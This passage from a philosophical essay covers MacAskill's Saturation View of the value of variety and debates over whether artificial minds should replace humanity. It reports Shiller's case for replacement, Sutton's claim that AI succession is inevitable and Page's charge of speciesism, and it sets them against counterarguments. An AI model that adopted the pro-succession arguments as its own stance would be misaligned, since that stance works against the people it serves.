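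The third argument is that many achievements have special value the first time. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica of it, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests the same might be true of lives or experiences. *Population ethics and the value of variety* gives examples on both sides. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. A musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again has wasted her effort. Hedonium resembles the ice cream much more than the song, so this argument gives a hedonist little reason to think hedonium's value declines with repetition.

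Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics, including the Repugnant Conclusion and gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous value. If the theory works, this supports it as a whole, but it doesn't show that anything is missing from Homogeneity.

### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, a life or experience adds less value when many similar ones exist. MacAskill compares possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. The first joys of a certain kind light up their part of the wheel, and later ones brighten it by less and less. He uses four steps to turn this idea into a measure of a world's value.

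1. Arrange all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together, and give each region a size. Welfare isn't part of an experience's type, so two experiences can be of the same type but differ in how good they are.
2. Let each good experience add intensity at its own point and, more weakly, at nearby points. The amount is proportional to its welfare.
3. Convert the intensity at each point into brightness, using a function φ that rises more and more slowly towards a limit.
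4. Add up the brightness over the whole landscape. Do the same separately for bad experiences, and subtract the result.

In symbols, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here s is a point in the landscape, and I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities there from good and bad experiences. C(s) sets how much value full brightness at s would contribute, and μ measures the size of regions. MacAskill assumes that the total of C over the landscape is finite, so value has an upper and a lower limit.

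His toy example has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is grey and represents very mild experiences, while the other eight types have coloured cells. Each coloured type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. The function φ(x) = x/(x + 1) converts intensity to brightness, so an intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

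Suppose the population has two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6 and a turquoise one with welfare −4. Red and turquoise are in corners, and purple is on an edge next to red.

- Red's total of 8 covers four cells, adding 2 to each.
- Purple's 6 covers six cells, adding 1 to each. Four of these are the red cells, which now have an intensity of 3.
- The positive brightness is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
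- Turquoise's 4 covers four cells with a negative intensity of 1 each, so the negative brightness is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2. A monoculture can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9.

In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, published about two weeks after the draft, MacAskill explains why he didn't base the view on Unification, the idea that identical experiences count only once. Under Unification, changing the shade of one background object would turn a worthless copy into a new experience with full value, so the best future might be a huge number of almost identical lives. On the Saturation View, a second blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, even if it is an exact copy. The value of an additional life falls much only when there are already a very large number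 of similar lives.

### Hedonium against posthumans

The nine-cell grid can rank the futures in this debate. Suppose, as the earlier comparison of welfare theories did for hedonism, that the same resources yield 1 unit of pleasure in common-sense utopia, 200 in the posthuman civilisation or 20,000 in the hedonium universe. Pleasure in utopia and the posthuman civilisation is spread evenly over the eight coloured types, while in the hedonium universe it all belongs to one of them.

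| Future | Total pleasure | Types used | Value on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Posthuman civilisation | 200 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Hedonium universe | 20,000 | 1 | just under 6 |

The posthumans rank first even though they have only a hundredth of hedonium's pleasure. But the ranking depends on how quickly the cells fill up. If all the pleasure totals were a thousand times larger, utopia would also beat hedonium, with a score of 8.9, and the posthumans could score barely any higher.

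MacAskill doesn't think the real landscape would fill up so easily. He suggests that it would need at least 10²⁴ cells, and that it might take 10³⁶ copies of one type to get more than halfway to that type's limit. If each life has one unit of welfare and lights only its own cell, then with the same kind of curve as in the toy example, one type can never be worth more than about 10³⁶ separate lives.

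Suppose there are 10⁵⁸ hedonium copies, matching Bostrom's estimate of the number of possible lives, and a hundredth as many posthumans, spread evenly over all the types. Suppose also that common-sense utopia has a hundred billion lives a century for a billion years, or 10¹⁸ in total. With these numbers, the Saturation View values the posthuman civilisation at about 10⁵⁶, the hedonium universe at about 10³⁶ and utopia at 10¹⁸. It strongly favours posthumans over hedonium but gives no support to a human-scale future, because utopia has too few lives to cover more than a tiny fraction of the types.

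Even posthumans could lose most of the achievable value if their lives were too alike. If the 10⁵⁶ lives covered only a millionth of the types, their value would fall by about 99 per cent, even if everyone were just as happy. MacAskill similarly argues that a future full of diverse lives, all with human origins or inspiration, might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible because it would leave out stranger forms of life. He adds that people who each chose the best life for themselves might all choose the same one. If they also valued variety, they might do better to agree to live differently.

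### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. The universe would be more varied, but that wouldn't benefit any of the people who lost out. Thornley cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

MacAskill replies that Variety is better because of the pattern of value in the world, not because it is better for each person. If Pareto ruled out all such claims, it would also rule out the view that art, knowledge or the natural world has value apart from anyone's welfare. He also returns to the comparison with a single life, in which someone who chooses variety over endless repetition of her best moment makes some of her moments worse. He argues that this is not a legitimate objection to her choice,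 because her life as a whole is richer.

A smaller case makes the objection clearer. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In the first world, one has a wonderful meal and the other has an equally enjoyable massage. In the second, both have the meal. Each person is equally well off in both worlds, yet a defender of variety has to say that the first world is better. We seem to be counting the boredom of an imaginary spectator who can see into both rooms.

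The total view could face a similar charge, since nobody feels the sum of everyone's welfare either. The usual answer is that a sum only combines things people do feel, while variety is a relation between experiences that may affect neither of them. A defender of variety can accept this difference and still think such relations matter, just as many people value equality between strangers who will never meet. People who think only welfare matters will find the sealed rooms decisive, but those who already value art or wilderness for its own sake have less reason to.

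One commenter on Forethought's announcement gives a more troubling example. If nobody had ever eaten anything like an M&M, and enough people had already lived a certain kind of blissful life, giving one person an M&M could be better than giving that life to any number of other people. The limit on each type's value implies this in extreme cases. MacAskill's main defence is to set the limit so high that these cases involve astronomical numbers of near-copies.

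### Lives in distant galaxies

On the Saturation View, the value of a new life can depend on people it will never affect. If aliens had already lived 10⁴⁰ lives like yours, another would add very little. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears criticise a rival theory for a similar fault. They object that adding up the average welfare of each generation makes the value of a new life depend on lives that seem irrelevant.

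MacAskill answers that anyone who values variety must accept some dependence of this kind, since experiences are only varied in relation to one another. He tries to limit this dependence by holding that when two groups' experiences cover separate parts of the landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. Aliens with very different experiences would therefore not affect how we should compare our own possible futures. If perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be reasonable to create something new instead of another replica.

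This answer works less well in an infinite universe. If every type of experience already has infinitely many instances, each type already adds as much value as it can, and creating another happy life adds nothing. MacAskill grants that we may well live in such a world. He could accept this result, or measure value with numbers that can be infinitely small, so that each new life still adds something. Even our best efforts would then only break ties between otherwise equally good worlds.

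Bostrom rejected Unification partly because it would prevent us from adding any pleasure or pain to an infinite universe. On the Saturation View we can add them, but they change the world's value by zero or an infinitesimal amount, which is hardly more comforting. The simplest version of the total view has a similar problem, since adding a finite amount of welfare to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. The Saturation View does better in infinite worlds that still have gaps, because filling a gap would measurably improve the world.

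### Who draws the map

The ranking of futures depends on which experiences count as similar. If a cheerful memory of a red door counts as very different from one of a blue door, engineers could fill much of the landscape of experiences with trivial variations. If all pleasures count as similar, a universe of hedonium might contain most of the available value.

MacAskill says we can treat the landscape as a mathematical device for producing a plausible theory, without assuming that it describes an independent fact about similarity. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who adjusts the landscape to match his own intuitions will get the results he wants. It follows John Stuart Mill in treating variety as the means by which free people discover which lives are worth living, so nobody could draw the landscape in advance. A defender of MacAskill might reply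 that every moral theory has to fit some judgements about cases. But a theory that needs a new choice for each awkward case gives us little guidance where our judgements are unclear.

One such choice is important for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape, so no number of them can match a varied world of excellent ones. He points out that a flash of creative insight can't be barely enjoyable in the way a bike ride can. This is plausible for single experiences but less so for whole lives, because a life can contain great joys and sufferings that almost cancel out. He is inclined to count experiences instead of lives, and accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives would then be better than a smaller population of wonderful ones.

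A commenter on Forethought's announcement asks how finely the map should distinguish between lives. If we copied one superb life, with friendship, sport, scholarship and art, across the universe, we would leave out the monk who devoted himself to one kind of painting. On a coarse map, the copied life may already cover most of what matters. But if the map is fine enough for the monk's life to add a great deal, we may end up collecting permutations of lives for their own sake.

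### Very bad worlds

MacAskill regards suffering as the strongest objection to his view. One option is to let goodness level off while badness keeps adding up. But then even a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a nearly certain utopia, and enough lives with wellbeing just below zero could outweigh any amount of bliss.

The other option is to let the badness of suffering level off too. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than one that repeats a single kind. But few people would think a hell was missing something if it left out one form of torture, so the argument from the lost wonderful moment has no obvious counterpart here. In his replies he offers a version that counts all suffering as one type, so variety doesn't make it worse. The badness of suffering would still have a limit, and it would reach a given limit sooner because all suffering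 would count toward it.

A limit on how bad a world can be leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. If a world already contained enough torture, adding a trillion more tortured people and one person with a barely good life could make the world better. The new victims would suffer as much as the earlier ones, but their suffering would hardly add to the total badness.

He replies that any theory that sets a lower limit on value and requires maximising expected value has a similar result. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain enormous suffering. An action would add one barely good life if the universe is empty, and a trillion miserable lives if it isn't. If the extra misery can reduce the total value by only a small enough amount, the theory implies that we should take the action. The problem therefore isn't unique to his view,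 but the example also gives some people a reason to reject limits on badness altogether.

A commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses* worries that the view would make farmed animals' suffering count for less, because so many suffer in similar ways. If it takes something like 10³⁶ similar experiences to get halfway to the limit, the number on farms is far too small for this to matter. But a universe of digital minds could reach that number, and people who accepted the limit would then have almost no reason to prevent the next copy of a mind in agony.

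## Whether humanity has a special claim to continue

A civilisation that valued variety would have some reason to preserve human beings, but very few of us would be enough. The argument for filling the universe with digital minds or posthumans also needs the premise that humanity has no claim strong enough to outweigh what they could do with the resources we use. Some philosophers accept this premise and conclude that we should let them replace us. Others think we are permitted, or even required, to preserve humanity when something better could take our place.

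### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller's 2017 article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes the most direct case for letting artificial minds replace humanity. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they could fall in love, write novels or enjoy a mathematical proof. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits, such as ageing, cruelty and desires we can never fulfil. Evolution gave us these traits because it favoured survival over well-being.

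His argument runs as follows.

1. We shouldn't improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.
2. There is no clear line between this and the Future Beneficence Principle: where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
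3. Human lives are far from the best possible. Artificial beings could have much better ones and use resources more efficiently.
4. Humanity could die out in comfort, at little cost to the people alive at the time.
5. So once we can design such beings, we should let our species end and leave its resources to them.

Most people accept the first step in the case of climate change. People who suffer from a warmer world may exist only because of the policies that warmed it, but few of us think this excuses the policies.

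The second step is harder to establish. Someone might object that lowering people's well-being is wrong but not raising it is permissible. Shiller replies that our choices about the far future don't raise or lower any particular person's well-being, because each option brings different people into existence. We can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one, and we could describe that choice as either a benefit or a harm. He also points out that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the far future. If only the bad effects counted, we would have to reject policies that did far more good than harm.

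The argument doesn't depend on the total view. Suppose the next generation will have a billion members, either humans at welfare 60 or artificial beings at welfare 90. The average view favours the artificial beings too. So does Frick's account, on which we have no reason to create happy people but should choose the better life if someone will exist anyway.

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone or asking anyone to commit suicide. Humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have human children. But he thinks a stronger thesis is about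 as plausible, on which we should also eliminate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings.

### Whether a good life is enough

We can accept a duty not to harm future generations and still reject Shiller's duty to improve their lives. Perhaps we owe those who come after us a good life, but not the best one available. Ruining the climate would then be wrong because it would leave people with bad lives, while having human children would be fine as long as their lives were good. This standard doesn't require comparing people's lives with how they would otherwise have gone, so Shiller's point about identity doesn't count against it. Awkwardly, if an engineer could run a mind with a happiness level of 70 or a different mind with a level of 90 for the same money, and 70 is good enough, she would have no duty to choose the happier one. Many people will think she should.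 But we can accept a duty to choose the better life when nothing else is at stake without accepting a duty to end our species.

Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, defends a similar standard for parents, a principle of parental responsibility on which they should try to give a child a good life. He prefers it to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which Shiller draws on. Under Savulescu's principle, people should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Applied to machines, this seems to favour artificial children. Balistreri thinks the principle is too demanding for parents, whose own happiness also matters. He also argues that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but this is less convincing, because the principle is about which child to have and not how many.

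Even the weaker standard might not protect humanity for long. Balistreri thinks humans might no longer be able to have satisfying lives if machines took over the most important roles in society. Responsible parents would then have to choose an artificial child. He considers letting humans live apart, in "reserves" on Earth or on planets without intelligent machines, but worries that they would lose the benefits of working with the machines. He also suggests that machines might learn humility and kindness from having us around, but says this would be a poor reason to create people if we expected their lives to go badly.

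### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

One of the three objections Shiller answers is that human weaknesses give our lives depth. He grants that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless, and replies that designers could include whatever obstacles made a life better, including neurotic insecurities and failed romances. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to manage money badly so that financial stability will mean more to them later.

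Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that building new minds will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. This reply is weaker if people can upload, since uploads don't need food or housing. Existing people might then get most of the benefits of being artificial without being replaced.

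The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. We protect gorillas and giant pandas without believing that their lives are as good as ours. Shiller replies that artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and that humanity has destroyed a great deal of natural diversity. It might also be unfair to give someone a worse life just to make the world more varied. If we still wanted humans, we could keep "a token number" in small communities.

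That last concession changes the thesis more than Shiller suggests. If some humans remain, the species hasn't died out, and the question is what share of resources it should get. Shiller is considering a single planet, where humans and artificial beings compete for the same land and energy. If the whole reachable universe is available, even common-sense utopia would be a token community, since it needs only about one star out of 2 × 10²¹.

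Shiller admits that some readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. They could deny that we will ever make artificial minds, or that we could know we had made them. They could hold that we owe future generations very little, which he considers an extreme view, or argue that humanity has some value that nothing else can replace. Being the product of undirected natural forces would qualify, he says, but treating that as our most important virtue seems arbitrary.

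### What the last generations would lose

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt that dying out would do so little harm to living people. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* summarises two thought experiments from Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). In one, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. In the other, everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but there will be no further generations. Scheffler expects that most of us would despair in both cases and lose interest in much of what we now do. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have less reason to look for a cure that might take 50 years to find.

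The infertility case is more revealing because nobody we love dies in a disaster. Scheffler infers that much of what gives our lives value depends on other people living after us, including people we have no personal connection to. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that this makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation relies on the next to give its life meaning, even though some generation must be the last. Danaher doubts that the troubles of some very distant generation would make our own lives meaningless.

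If Scheffler is right, the last few generations would lose more under Shiller's proposal than Shiller estimates. That doesn't show that a human future would be better than an artificial one, because Shiller's principle requires only that the loss be small compared with the benefit, which would go to every later generation. The size of the loss would also depend on whether the last humans could regard artificial beings as people who would carry on after them.

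Danaher thinks they could, and turns Scheffler's idea into a case for creating artificial offspring:

1. The lives of those who come after us are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to preserve what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that such lives will continue.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to ensure this.
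5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher supports the fourth step by imagining beings who share our concerns but are sturdier than we are. They could survive long journeys through space without oxygen or water, and they might finish scientific and artistic projects that we could not. Creating them would also avoid the burdens that pregnancy places on women.

His conclusion is much milder than Shiller's. He offers one reason for creating artificial offspring, which concerns the meaning of our lives rather than the welfare of the new beings, and which other considerations might outweigh. He also says that people could go on having biological children, so his argument favours adding artificial beings without removing humans.

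To test whether artificial offspring would be good enough, Danaher changes the doomsday case. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, and a computer virus will destroy them all 30 days after you die. He finds this about as upsetting as the original. Readers who agree would care about such beings, but they might still prefer human descendants, just as a person can be horrified by the destruction of any city and still care most about her own.

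Danaher also recommends judging whether artificial offspring are conscious by their behaviour, as we do with other people. But other people also have brains like ours, which gives us evidence we wouldn't have for a machine.

He wants the offspring to be only slightly more capable than humans, so that they still care about what we care about. His argument therefore gives no support to the hedonium universe and little to a civilisation of posthumans whose aims we couldn't recognise.

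### Material, origin and the comparison with racism

Danaher holds that a being's moral status should depend on what it is like now and not on how it came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom state this idea more exactly, using two principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky:

- Substrate non-discrimination: two beings that work in the same way and have the same experiences are equal in moral status, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon.
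- Ontogeny non-discrimination: two such beings are also equal in moral status if one was born and the other was built.

A conscious upload that worked exactly as the original brain did would therefore have the same moral status as a human being, and so would a perfect duplicate of a person assembled in a laboratory. The principles don't settle how to treat beings that differ from us in other ways, and some digital minds may differ from each other more than a human does from a cat. They also don't imply that beings with equal moral status must live under identical rules. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely limit how often anyone used it, so similar limits on how often digital minds copy themselves need not be discriminatory.

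Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They point out that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals. Even if we may give more help to members of our own communities, as states already do for their citizens, this wouldn't justify favouring all humans over all digital minds, because an artificial colleague or adviser could play a larger part in someone's life than a stranger on another continent.

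Giving humans a higher status because of our abilities raises a different problem. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argue that many common views about moral standing would threaten humanity's priority. Suppose we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain, and the average insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the present population. If rational deliberation matters instead, AI systems that deliberate consciously at least as well as we do would deserve at least equal rights. They say it seems suspiciously self-serving to set a threshold that puts us above every other animal while denying that anything could have a still higher status.

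They agree that the common views have these implications but disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to think that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that takes that priority away.

### Williams and the question of sides

Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He accepted that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important. But he thought critics of human favouritism wrongly assume that we need the universe's approval, because human beings matter to us and we are the ones deciding what to do.

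He also denied that favouring humans is like racism. Racists rarely treat "he is white" as a complete reason to treat someone better. They usually rely on false claims about intelligence or character as well. But "she's a human being" can be a complete reason for pulling a stranger out of a river.

Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that things will never go well in our part of the universe until someone removes us. A person who thought only about the total good might feel obliged to help them. Williams thought the relevant question would be "Which side are you on?"

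His account of racism is too generous to racists. Some racists have treated "he is one of us" as reason enough and felt no need for theories about intelligence. A reason isn't good just because people accept it as complete. Still, the aliens example shows how strange it would be to expect people to help remove themselves because someone had calculated that the universe would be better for it.

Williams's argument supports our freedom to resist replacement, but it doesn't show that a human future is better. The aliens could be right that another future would be better, and their own loyalties could be just as legitimate as ours. The argument gives us much less reason to object if the aliens, or digital minds, want to settle galaxies we have never visited, unless they would later threaten us.

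### Agar on creating stronger claims than our own

As Shulman and Bostrom describe it, Nicholas Agar's argument in *Humanity's End* (2010) is that we have a reason, at least as humans, not to create posthumans. On his argument, posthumans might have greater moral status, more power or more potential for well-being than we do. They would then have stronger claims to scarce resources, and we might be obliged to hand over what we have.

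It can be respectable to avoid taking on future obligations. A couple may decide against a third child because it would be entitled to time and money that their first two need, without believing that the family would be worse with three children. Similarly, Agar's argument doesn't depend on a human future being better than a posthuman one. Agar even assumes that posthumans would benefit more from the resources than we would. Shiller considers this kind of caution selfish.

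Shulman and Bostrom add that, on a strict person-affecting view, we would have a duty not to create such beings if they would harm people who exist now, but the duty may not apply if the harm came several generations later. By then, our choice would probably have changed which humans existed. Those humans would not have existed without that choice, so they couldn't complain that it had made them worse off.

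Agar's argument is unusual because it can count against adding posthumans as well as against replacing humans with them. Even peaceful newcomers could have stronger claims than ours. This matters less if they wouldn't need anything we have. If they had 20 billion galaxies to live in, they would gain almost nothing from our solar system, although a strict utilitarian would still want them to have it.

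The argument also fails once the posthumans exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should then transfer everything to them and let humanity perish if we were no longer useful. Many other moral theories would treat giving away all our possessions as generous but not obligatory, and would forbid anyone to take them from us.

### Cohen on keeping valuable things

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011) that we have reason to keep existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. A collector who would burn any painting she owned to get a slightly better one seems to care about the amount of value in her collection but not about the paintings. Cohen thought that valuing something properly includes wanting that very thing to continue.

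Unlike Williams's appeal to sides, Cohen's reason for preserving humanity doesn't depend on being human. Cohen distinguished valuing something for its own particular worth from valuing it because of a personal connection, as someone might treasure an old eraser. His reason rests on the first kind of valuing, so a visitor from another galaxy who recognised that humanity was valuable would also have some reason to let it continue. Cohen's argument therefore gives everyone a reason to regard the end of humanity as a loss, even if what followed was better, rather than merely permitting humans to prefer themselves.

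He didn't claim that existing things must always be preserved, so an enormous gain could still justify replacing them. Someone who gave existing value ten times the weight of new value would still choose a future a billion times as valuable over common-sense utopia if she couldn't have both.

It is also unclear what existing thing Shiller's proposal would ask us to give up. Everyone now alive would still die in the ordinary way, but the species would disappear, along with the customs and relationships that connect its generations. Cohen was attached to All Souls, his Oxford college, which outlives its fellows because new ones keep joining. If artificial beings joined human institutions and carried them on, some of what Cohen wanted to protect might survive human extinction.

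His argument counts much more against replacing humanity than against adding new minds alongside it, because adding them need not destroy what already exists. It would also count strongly against addition for someone who valued lifeless galaxies as they are and thought that filling them with minds would destroy something worth keeping.

### Replacing one's own family

Nina Panickssery makes a more personal objection in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*. She doesn't try to justify a definition of moral value that includes only biological humans, and admits that doing so would be hard. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilise or kill them to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She has the same kind of preference for humanity, and objects to philosophies under which she should welcome its replacement.

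Sterilising or killing relatives is much worse than anything Shiller proposes. A closer comparison is a couple who could have a healthy biological child but choose to raise someone else's because they expect that child to have a better life. We might admire them, but few of us think every couple should do the same. Panickssery can therefore argue that people who want human descendants are doing nothing wrong, even when they could raise happier artificial ones.

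She would accept a very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as happened between our ape ancestors and us. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might accept posthuman descendants who came from uploads of her family, provided the uploads and everyone in between had lives as real as ours. So she objects to losing the line of descent, and could accept a future without any biological humans.

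Commenters question how much weight a built-in preference deserves. One says he also has a built-in desire to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. A preference for one's own family is easier to endorse after reflection, because people can love their children without wronging anyone else's. But this preference could still do harm if it left no room for other minds that deserved to exist.

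Panickssery agrees that her preference is relative. She values her family more than other people's, and would find it odd to say that others should also value her family more than their own. Her argument therefore can't show that a human future is impartially better, and an artificial civilisation could use the same reasoning to prefer its own descendants. She hopes people can agree on a right to prefer their own families, and on a shared wish for the species to continue.

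### Adding minds without replacing us

One commenter on Panickssery's post proposes dividing the universe between "Mundane Mandy", who wants flourishing friends and family in biological bodies, and "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who cares about the total good and not about what minds are made of. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest. Another commenter thinks we could reach about ten billion light years. Mandy would then have a thousandth of the reachable volume, so if galaxies are spread evenly, Gavin would lose only 0.1 per cent of what he wanted. Mandy would have some 20 million galaxies, far more than common-sense utopia requires.

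Williams, Cohen, Scheffler and Panickssery could all accept a division like this, at least if it were safe. Their arguments concern the survival of something we already have or care about, and none requires distant galaxies to stay empty. They give reasons to prefer the shared future to one in which digital minds take everything, but they don't defend the claim that a future with only human beings would be best.

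The division wouldn't satisfy people who care about what happens everywhere. Another commenter points out that filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for factory farms in another. Someone who thinks creating digital minds is wrong in itself would object to Gavin's share however far away it was.

Humanity might also disappear from its own share even if nobody took that share away. In an optimistic story from Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. The remaining humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they found sexbots more fun than real relationships. Nobody violates their rights, so an objection to force wouldn't apply, but Cohen could still regret the loss. One of Panickssery's commenters raises a less voluntary possibility, in which most people come to see having an unenhanced child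 as abuse and stop others from doing it. A protected region would then preserve human life only if its inhabitants could keep their own rules about having children.

### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied how ordinary people judge human extinction, with 2,507 participants drawn from the British public, the American public and UK students. They tested a prediction by Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1 per cent would also destroy humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree. The experiments used a slightly altered version of this comparison, as Schubert explained in a 2018 talk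 titled *Psychology of Existential Risk*.

In research by Schubert and colleagues, participants thought that we should prevent human extinction, but they didn't generally find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors for humanity to recover. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm to people, or when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. The researchers concluded that people had focused on the immediate death and suffering. Participants judged extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

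People could give these answers and still attach special value to humanity. Gradual replacement would avoid the sudden deaths that troubled participants most, but it might also remove human beings from the future, a loss participants never had to consider separately because none of the catastrophes left flourishing successors behind. A participant who wanted to save a utopian future might have cared about the good lives in it or about human beings living them. One commenter on Panickssery's post thinks it highly likely that most people would oppose replacement by AI in the foreseeable future. Another doubts that any outcome would appeal to more than half the population. Both are guesses, and a survey would have to describe the successors in some detail to test them.

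## Which successors would carry on what matters

Shiller's argument for replacement assumes that we could choose what our successors are like, and so could make ones that fall in love and write novels. The minds that actually arise might do neither, but premise 6 requires them to be of the right kind. Some successionists take this problem seriously, while others expect almost any successor to be good.

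### The case for letting AI succeed us

Moravec, who thought of intelligent machines as our children, later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we could no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), makes the same comparison. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints part of a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

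In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single government and no agreed view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

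He concluded that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed us, and he has urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

The last step is doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people rarely run countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if all four steps are correct, they only predict who will end up in charge. That wouldn't make the outcome good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make death good. If succession is inevitable, resisting it might be pointless, but people could still influence which successors they got. A commenter on *Varieties of doom* similarly reads that essay as arguing that unenhanced humans can't compete, so the choice is between different successors.

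Google co-founder Larry Page apparently goes further. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Page argued with Elon Musk. According to Tegmark, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free, and accused Musk of being "speciesist". Tegmark's account of the conversation may not do justice to Page's reasons.

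Others hope existing people could become the successors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a 2017 blog post that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it (quoted in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*). In May 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

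The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants humanity to give way only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in 2025. His two main criteria are that the successor should be conscious and that it should keep developing new powers and kinds of experience, which he calls autopoiesis. These would exclude a machine that felt nothing or one that repeated a single pleasure forever. But a conscious civilisation that kept inventing new forms of cruelty could meet both criteria, so Faggella needs a further condition about how successors treat one another.

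### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument against expecting almost any successor to be good. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality, including the standards we use to revise it. Human values have many parts, and he thinks that losing just one of several could ruin everything. He gives three examples:

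- A mind with all our values except boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind values the feelings we enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and does neither.
- A mind values everything we do except experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky says he has no problem with a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like us, enjoy pleasures he can't empathise with and pursue aims he could never understand. He thinks the future will look like that if things go right. Elsewhere he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved them independently. He fears a universe full of paperclips, made by a machine whose only goal is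 to have as many as possible.

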